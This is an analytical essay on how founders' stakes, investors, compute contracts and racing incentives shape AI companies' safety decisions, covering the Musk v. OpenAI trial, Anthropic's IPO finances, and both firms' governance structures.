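OpenAI accused Musk of quoting the journal selectively. Its reply, *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published longer passages from Brockman's notes and argued that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wanted a for-profit structure because a nonprofit could not raise enough money. The November notes do show Brockman weighing other things. He ranked a public benefit corporation first, a well-funded nonprofit second and leaving to start something new third. He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI said that Musk had a financial interest too, since he had demanded majority ownership and said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* points out that OpenAI's reply did not address the passage about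 $1 billion.

At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Brockman whether he just happened to be $30 billion richer. Brockman answered, "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission," according to Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). He said he received his stake in 2018, when OpenAI's commercial success was uncertain, and did not take part in the board vote that approved it.

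Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo also asked Brockman why he had not donated most of the stake to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Brockman admitted that he had never made a $100,000 donation he promised in 2015, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026). He pointed out that the nonprofit now held more than $150 billion in equity.

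Brockman had financial interests besides his OpenAI stake. In 2017, Altman gave him a share, then worth $10 million, of the family office that manages Altman's private wealth. The head of Musk's family office wrote that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. Brockman also owned shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI was planning to buy its chips, and he had argued for a merger between the two companies. He testified that he had told colleagues about the investment but had not told Musk directly.

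The journal is better evidence of Brockman's motives than his testimony is. He wrote it for himself, before he had the stake, whereas he testified as a defendant with almost $30 billion to protect. It shows that he thought about his own wealth while deciding what kind of company OpenAI should become, but he might have made the same choice without that prospect because OpenAI needed capital. Musk's lawyers also picked the passages from hundreds of pages, so the passages are weak evidence of how often Brockman thought about money.

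The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle the question. The journal passages concern OpenAI's structure and its relationship with Musk, and they are not evidence that Brockman ever changed a statement about safety for money.

### How much to discount a founder's assurance

A simple calculation shows what it means to give a statement less weight. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model is safe. The founder will always call a safe model safe, but might also call a dangerous one safe. After hearing the founder's assurance, the listener should think the chance that the model is safe is

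0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × the chance that the founder would call a dangerous model safe).

| Chance that the founder would call a dangerous model safe | Listener's estimate after the assurance |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 92% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% |

If a large stake raises the founder's chance of wrongly calling a dangerous model safe from 20% to 60%, the assurance is weaker evidence but still useful. If the founder would say the same thing whatever the facts, the listener learns nothing and stays at 70%. In this example, the assurance never lowers the listener's estimate that the model is safe. A conflict of interest is a reason to discount what the founder says, partly or entirely, but not to believe the opposite.

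The same conflict of interest makes some statements more credible. A founder with billions at stake has little reason to say the company's own model is dangerous unless it is, so listeners should take such an admission seriously. But they should also consider whether the founder is describing a real defect or advertising the model's power.

Nobody knows the percentages for any real founder. Outsiders could estimate them by checking many past assurances, but founders make few statements precise enough to check.

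### Why rich founders disagree about the danger

Founders with large stakes in AI companies don't always give similar warnings, which suggests that their stakes don't determine what they say. Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and he treats the resulting concentration of wealth as a threat to society. Musk expects at least as much automation but presents it far more cheerfully. Fore reports that in November 2025 he predicted work would become optional, like playing a sport or growing vegetables. The comparison is imperfect because Musk is much richer than Amodei, but both own very large stakes in companies that sell AI.

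Founders with very different stakes can also say similar things, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to what a founder will say. Altman, who has almost no financial exposure to OpenAI's shares, said in September 2026 that he would slow the company's development. Amodei, who has more than $20 billion in Anthropic shares, promised in November to pace his company's development.

Critics can reply that different companies profit from different messages. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, so warnings may help it more than they would help a company with a different reputation. This is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to test. If a critic says that Amodei warns about AI and Musk sounds cheerful because each message is profitable, then no statement by either man could count against the theory. To avoid this, the critic would have to predict which message would raise a particular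 company's share price, then check whether the founder changes the message when it stops being profitable.

The disagreement does much less to clear founders of bias in their safety assurances, where every company profits from the same message.

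## Investors, computing contracts and the pressure to release

Founders' shares are only one of the financial influences on safety decisions. A frontier lab also has investors who expect growth, suppliers who expect payment and customers who can leave. All three would put pressure on even a founder who had given away every share. Anthropic has disclosed far more about these pressures than OpenAI.

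### The next round of funding

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and then raised about $105 billion more by selling new shares to the public and to business partners. But it has promised to spend several times that on computing. It says in its prospectus that it may need more financing "sooner than expected", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

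A company that may have to sell shares again has a practical reason to care about their price. Suppose Anthropic needs another $50 billion. If investors value it at $1.27 trillion, as they did at the end of its first day of trading, they would get 3.8% of the company. At half that valuation, they would get 7.3%, which would dilute the existing shareholders more.

The share price depends on future growth. Before the listing, Anthropic's owners hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion, based on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, which would have to nearly triple to meet the forecast. A long halt to new models could make investors doubt the forecast, and the share price would then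 fall well before revenue did.

Investors may already have reacted this way once. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. Dagens PS reports that AI companies' shares then fell sharply. Anthropic was not yet listed, and investors may have feared a slowdown across the industry, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that slowed down alone.

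### Conditions attached to the money

Some backers have promised Anthropic money that it will receive only if it meets certain targets. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on milestones, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion installments that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic has in place, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

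The chip company Broadcom has terms that depend on revenue. Anthropic can cover some of its payments for leased Broadcom equipment with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses its revenue targets, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the extra interest would be about $1.7 billion a year, and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares worth

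$42 billion ÷ 0.85 ≈ $49.4 billion.

No term in the published accounts of these deals requires Anthropic to release a model or cut short a safety test. But if holding back a model caused Anthropic to miss a revenue target, the delay would cost it more than the lost sales alone, whether or not anyone at Broadcom had a view about safety.

A company that needs tens of billions of dollars at a time also has few possible backers. Nolan reports that Anthropic's backers include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. A founder who objected to taking money from a particular government might struggle to raise it elsewhere.

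### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Several of Anthropic's largest investors also sell it computing power. In November 2025, for example, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*, Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, much of it potentially on Nvidia chips. The investors could therefore expect to get much of their money back as sales.

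The table shows similar pairs of deals. Its figures for Anthropic's purchases come mainly from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), and those for the chip company AMD come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

| Supplier | Money it has put in or promised | What Anthropic expects to spend with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $13 billion since 2023, with an option to invest $20 billion more | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
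| Google | Up to $40 billion promised in April 2026, on top of earlier investments | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion promised in 2025 | At least $44.9 billion from November 2026 |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in convertible notes | About $161 billion in equipment leases |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion | More than $20 billion |

Anthropic has promised to spend more than $8 with Amazon for every dollar Amazon has invested so far. Amazon's stake in Anthropic has also risen greatly in value. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Every supplier in the table except Amazon took part in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the public offering, as did Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

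These companies would not all gain from the same decision. They supply Anthropic's computing, so they do better if it keeps needing more, but they also own shares in it and would lose heavily if one of its models caused a disaster. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop competing models, so they could pick up customers if Anthropic fell behind. According to CNA, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

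The suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic. Mint reports that Amazon, for example, has no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. But suppliers can have influence without formal control. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, but it offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back within days. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their customers, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them.

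Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on these companies. It uses chips from several makers and plans to lease more capacity in data centers that other partners run for it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Raising money on the stock market also helps, because a company with cash can choose its suppliers more freely. Amodei said on the day of the listing that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing," according to Hindustan Times. It is plausible that the money will help Anthropic resist pressure from suppliers, but the listing also gave it many new shareholders who can sell whenever growth disappoints them.

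### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $500 billion to $900 billion. The company kept signing contracts in autumn 2026, and reporters counted different things. According to CNA, a confidential September draft of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion in commitments with six partners, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* put the total at roughly $500 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that some estimates combine firm obligations with spending that may never happen.

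The most complete figure comes from Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10, which gives $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Infobae reports that about $213.8 billion of the slightly lower total Anthropic gave a week earlier depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and permits, which leaves roughly three-quarters firm. Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March, but it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their computers.

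Anthropic's customers have made no similar promise. The Los Angeles Times quotes a warning in the prospectus that many can stop spending "at any time and for any reason". Many also pay for each unit of text or code that Claude processes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so they can cut their bills by using it less. The five biggest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

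The bills are manageable at first. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, but its cash and the money from the listing would cover that more than three times over. The harder period comes later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year leaves about $381 billion over three and a quarter years, or

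$381 billion ÷ 3.25 ≈ $117 billion a year.

That is about 1.7 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and it excludes staff and all other costs. The company can meet these bills if its revenue keeps growing quickly, but probably not if growth stops.

Fixed bills also make a pause in training more expensive. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If that share held in the following year, a three-month halt to all such work would leave Anthropic paying about $12 billion for computing it could not use as planned. A company that paid only for the computing it used would save that money.

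But Anthropic could still use the computers during a delay. It says that demand for Claude exceeds the computing it has available, so it could use some of the spare capacity to serve customers. It could also run more safety tests. The contracts therefore discourage a delay of a few weeks less than a long halt, during which customers might lose interest in aging models.

Signing fewer contracts is also expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing bought at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. This was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Founders who want to avoid such losses have to commit to computing years before they know how many customers they will have or how dangerous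 the models will be.

### Why new models matter so much

Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). If that is right, delaying one model may also delay those planned after it.

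The third quarter offers some support. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, down from 144% growth in the second. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. But he also mentions seasonal effects, and a shortage of computing may have limited what Anthropic could sell. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, so the quarter does not show that a brief period with a weaker model would ruin a company.

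Anthropic kept releasing models after Amodei's call to slow down. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day before it set the price range for its shares. With releases this frequent, some would fall close to any important date, so the timing is weak evidence that the listing influenced them. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organizations, which shows that a company can earn money from a model without making it available to everyone.

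Anthropic said the call to slow down applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, not to current ones, Dagens PS reports. That removes the direct contradiction, but a harder problem remains if thezvi is right to read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Anthropic would then be telling investors that it needs the models Amodei most wants to slow down.

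### A race between two companies

David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A simple model with invented numbers shows why sincere founders might take part in such a race.

Two companies each decide whether to be careful or to rush. If both are careful, each earns 50, with a 5% risk of catastrophe. If only one rushes, it earns 80 and the careful one earns 20, with a 12% risk. If both rush, each earns 50, with a 20% risk. In a catastrophe, both earn nothing.

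Suppose at first that both companies consider a catastrophe no worse than earning nothing. The table gives one company's expected earnings, which are its earnings multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company is careful | 95% × 50 = 47.5 | 88% × 20 = 17.6 |
| Company rushes | 88% × 80 = 70.4 | 80% × 50 = 40 |

Each company expects more from rushing than from being careful, whether its rival is careful (70.4 against 47.5) or rushes (40 against 17.6). So both rush and expect 40 each, although they would expect 47.5 each if both were careful.

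Now suppose that each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of L. If the rival is careful, being careful is better when

47.5 − 0.05L > 70.4 − 0.12L, or L > 22.9 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 327.

If the rival rushes, being careful is better when

17.6 − 0.12L > 40 − 0.20L, or L > 22.4 ÷ 0.08 = 280.

A company should therefore be careful whatever its rival does if it puts the loss above about 327, which is only about four times the 80 it could earn by winning the race. Anyone who believed these risks and cared about the people who might die would surely put the loss much higher. This makes it harder to explain why founders who warn of catastrophe keep racing.

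The founders may privately think the danger is much smaller. If each risk were a tenth as large, the loss would have to exceed about 4,180 before being careful was always better. Or they may count only what they and their shareholders would lose. Either explanation would give listeners reason to doubt the warnings or the founders' concern for the public.

But founders may also believe that holding back would not reduce the risk. Suppose that when one company is careful and the other rushes, the risk is 20% instead of 12%, because the reckless company sets the pace. Being careful against a rival that rushes is then worth 16 − 0.20L, and rushing is worth 40 − 0.20L. Rushing is better by 24 however large L is, so even a founder who is terrified of a catastrophe could still join the race.

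Anthropic has used similar reasoning. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that when the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not keep its models safe, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that one company's promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that Anthropic already believed in 2023 that leading on safety required building advanced models itself.

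Founders may be right that rivals would carry on if their own company held back, but the belief is also convenient, since it lets them keep building the product that makes them rich. They would have a stronger case if they could show that rivals keep the same pace when one company slows down. If rivals slow down too, even partly, the argument for rushing is weaker.

In the model, even companies that care only about profit do better by slowing down together (47.5 each) than by all rushing (40 each), so Amodei's proposal for the whole industry fits both a sincere founder and a purely commercial one. A company's support for an enforceable penalty would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it expected to win without one. In this example, a penalty of more than 22.9 for rushing would make being careful the better choice even for a company that ignored the wider harm.

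Real companies face more than one rival and make these decisions repeatedly, so they can respond to what others do. That makes cooperation easier if they can observe each other's training, and harder if they can't.

### Whether only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier

Some critics argue that competition makes founders' beliefs almost irrelevant. They say frontier models cost so much that only large technology companies and major investors can pay for them. These backers would not risk tens of billions of dollars on a company that might shelve its best model for the public good, so they would give their money and computing power to a less scrupulous competitor. The critics conclude that every company left at the frontier will eventually behave as if it cared only about profit, even if its founders care about much more.

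Anthropic's own statements support parts of this argument. According to Financial Express, its prospectus says that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, and that it competes for computing with much richer companies. Safety work also competes for money with computing power and expensive staff. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. This figure means little without comparable ones from other companies. It sounds low for a company founded on safety, but some safety work needs little computing.

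If the argument is right, investors should also avoid companies that reserve the right to put safety before profit. But Anthropic told investors that its governance might reduce the value of their shares, gave them no way to outvote the founders, and still completed the largest public offering on record. Critics can reply that investors bought the shares because they did not expect Anthropic to use that freedom. The offering is not enough to show whether the critics are right, because Anthropic's new shareholders have not yet faced a long and expensive delay.

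Competing companies also have more choice than the strongest version of the argument implies. A company has to raise enough money to keep up, but it does not have to maximize profit. Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, although research and other costs used up all of that. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their other businesses and could survive a delay more easily than OpenAI. Yet OpenAI shelved a planned release in September 2026 over safety concerns. The argument is more convincing when applied to years of restraint than to a delay of a month or two.

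### Whether customers pay for safety

If customers prefer safer models, a company may not have to choose between safety and profit. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it believes the market will reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. Nolan writes that the company became a favorite of business customers partly because of its focus on safety. In a funding announcement from Anthropic (2025), Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ, said business leaders had told his firm that Claude was reliable and "built on a trustworthy foundation". But ICONIQ had just led an investment in Anthropic, so Makan had a financial reason to praise Claude.

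Customers' spending is a less biased source of evidence. According to Hindustan Times, the number of organizations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in the year to September 2026. A reputation for caution therefore did not drive businesses away, but many of these customers were buying a tool that writes software well, so the increase does not show that they paid for caution.

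Some evidence suggests that customers care more about how well the product works than about its safety. Anthropic told investors that people who use Claude on their own often persuade their employers to adopt it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Those people know how useful Claude is, but probably few have studied its safety tests. If thezvi is right about the third quarter, customers also responded quickly when a competitor's model was better. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety spending were uncertain.

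Customers also have reason to pay for only some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that keeps its data private and does not delete its files, because either failure would harm the bank. It gains much less from a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Some research protects both customers and outsiders, such as work on making models follow instructions reliably. But when a precaution protects only outsiders, the customer has little reason to pay more for it or to wait for a later release.

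In the two-company race, customers could change the result without paying extra. The rushing company earns 80 out of 100 because most customers switch to it. If enough customers stayed with the careful company to keep its rival's earnings below about 54, being careful would be the better choice for both companies, even if neither considered the harm a catastrophe would do to others. Researchers could look for this loyalty by comparing how many customers leave a company that delays a model for safety reasons with how many leave one that delays a model for technical reasons.

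## Company structures meant to protect safety decisions from profit

Founders who expect commercial pressure can set limits on their own decisions in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built limits on profit-seeking into their legal structures, which turns a promise about safety into an enforceable rule. The rule's effectiveness depends on who can enforce it. A director with the legal power to stop a release may have no reason to use it, or may lose to people who have no formal power.

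### OpenAI's first two forms

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, the structure that limits investors' influence most strictly. It had no shareholders to demand growth, but it also couldn't raise billions for computing from investors who wanted a return. In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit board's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

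A cap that high does little to change everyday decisions, because an investor who has made five times their money can still make much more. The board was the stronger protection. Its directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and most could not own any of the company.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

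On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. After five days of pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff, the board took Altman back. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats.

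The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it gave way because the staff could leave for jobs at Microsoft, which would have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no employees. Any board faces the same threat if its company's staff own valuable shares and can easily find work elsewhere.

But the episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions than it first appears. Some employees probably signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had barely explained itself. It is also unclear how much safety contributed to the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Toner said the same year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, since misleading a board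 about safety would also damage its trust. A board that refused to release one particular model, and published its reasons, might keep more of the company's staff.

### The 2025 restructuring

Some of OpenAI's later investors made their funding conditional on the company adopting a more ordinary structure. SoftBank, for example, could halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

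In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the profit caps and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake and a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It also appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

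The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change in return for several commitments. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. The company must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

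As written, OpenAI's rule about safety questions is stricter than the one for Anthropic's directors, who have to weigh safety against shareholders' returns. It also gives a role to attorneys general, who own no OpenAI shares. But they have many other duties and would rarely know that a safety test had gone badly unless someone told them.

The foundation is better placed to know, but it is less independent. When the new structure took effect, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, and the terms required only two directors who did not, within a year. The foundation's directors therefore mostly supervise themselves. Its charitable work also depends on the share price. The foundation's equity was worth more than $150 billion in May 2026, so a halt that halved the price would cost it over $75 billion.

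### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit could have shown whether a court would enforce OpenAI's original promise. Musk had put $38 million into the nonprofit in its first years. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use money for its intended charitable purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to unwind the for-profit structure, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted Altman off the board, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

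OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It said Musk knew this and had sued because he could not control the company by himself. Altman testified that the founders did not think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a better-than-human form of AI, "could be under the control of any one person".

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's early exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, or whether the two men had breached it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question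 of fact based on substantial evidence.

The case is therefore very little evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise, but it illustrates a problem with enforcing one. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in several steps over ten years. A plaintiff may have little harm to show after the first step, but may be too late to sue by the last.

### How control of Anthropic works

After OpenAI's board crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told all of them that it could not, TIME reports. He was confident because of the company's structure, which Anthropic has since made much more complicated.

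The base of Anthropic's structure is its status as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify how much weight to give each.

In 2023, Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can choose and remove four of the seven directors, but it does not run Anthropic or set its strategy. thezvi notes that the rules for one of the trust's four seats are more complicated, which matters because three of the seven seats would not be a majority.

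The founders' special share came much later. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the plan to give the founders extra votes was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The software company Palantir has a similar arrangement for its founders.

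Anthropic now has five classes of shares. The table combines descriptions of them from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, thezvi and The Tech Portal.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
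| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. For example, if those shareholders voted 60 to 40 in favor of a merger, 60% of the share's votes would count in favor.

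The block stays at 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, Financial Express reports. If all seven vote the same way, they have

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%,

and all other shareholders together have less than 39%.

### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share begins to lapse when Anthropic has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, or about a year and a half in total, the company takes the share back without paying for it, according to Libnanews's description of the final prospectus. In October, the Los Angeles Times put the period at about three years, which may reflect an earlier version of the document.

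As founders left, control would become more concentrated before it ended. If four of the seven left, two of the remaining three could direct most decisions. Two of the seven, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings.

Once the founders' share is gone, the trust can continue to choose most of the board, and Class A shareholders elect the rest. Directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups, with only about a third up for election each year, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. This would slow down a hostile buyer, but also shareholders who wanted a more cautious board. The trust is supposed to matter more than the founders in the long run, but until then both have power and could disagree.

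### If the trust and the founders disagreed

The Los Angeles Times says it is murky what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety. If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees could not forbid the release or dismiss Dario Amodei. They could ask the directors they elected to stop it and, if those directors refused, replace them. The new majority could block the release or appoint another chief executive. The founders' 50.1% could not keep the old directors in place, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's seats.

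But the founders may have another option. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would vote with their Class E shares, which he says Anthropic allots almost entirely according to how much stock each employee has pledged to charity. stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit*, written before the filing, also reported that an employee share class would have the deciding vote on certain questions, but did not say which.

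If thezvi is right, the trustees could face the same combination of leaders and staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, except that at Anthropic the leaders and staff would have legal votes and wouldn't need to threaten to resign. Giving the most votes to employees who have pledged the most stock should help, since they have less to gain personally from a high share price. But their chosen charities would still gain from it, and they would be voting on a dispute involving their own bosses.

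A safeguard against the trustees is still reasonable, because they could be wrong about a model or come under the influence of someone hostile to Anthropic's purpose. When Anthropic created the trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Investors have an interest in quick growth, so employees may be safer holders of this power. People who neither own Anthropic stock nor work for the founders would provide a more independent check.

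The trustees also need to know when to act. Anthropic intends to have five, with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Financial Express. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and thezvi thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Governance experience might be enough for trustees to notice that executives were hiding something, but it would help less in judging whether a test had missed a dangerous ability. They would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts for that.

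The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is known for work on AI safety. Financial Express also reports that Liddell proposed to buy $3 million of Anthropic shares in the offering. That is far less than a founder's holding, but it means at least one of the committee's two members planned to own more of the company.

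The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's directors has also had a side effect on the board's independence. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the company does not have to keep executives off the committee that handles board nominations. Reuters reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, on the committee. The trustees still decide who fills the seats they elect, but she can help shape the list of candidates.

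### Who could take the directors to court

Critics of public benefit corporations say that shareholders can sue over lost profit, whereas nobody can sue over lax safety. Delaware law is slightly more generous than that. Shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit, and the failure could in principle be too little attention to safety. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's price on December 1, $2 million would buy

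$2,000,000 ÷ $110.76 ≈ 18,000 shares.

A wealthy donor or a safety-minded fund could easily afford that, but winning in court would be much harder. A court will accept the directors' decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Under the law, owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when weighing profit against the public benefit. A director with billions of dollars in stock could therefore count as disinterested when deciding whether to delay a model.

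People who own no shares cannot use this law. Someone injured by a model could bring an ordinary claim for damages, but only after the injury, and would have to prove what caused it. Such claims offer little protection against the catastrophes that Anthropic's founders say they fear most.

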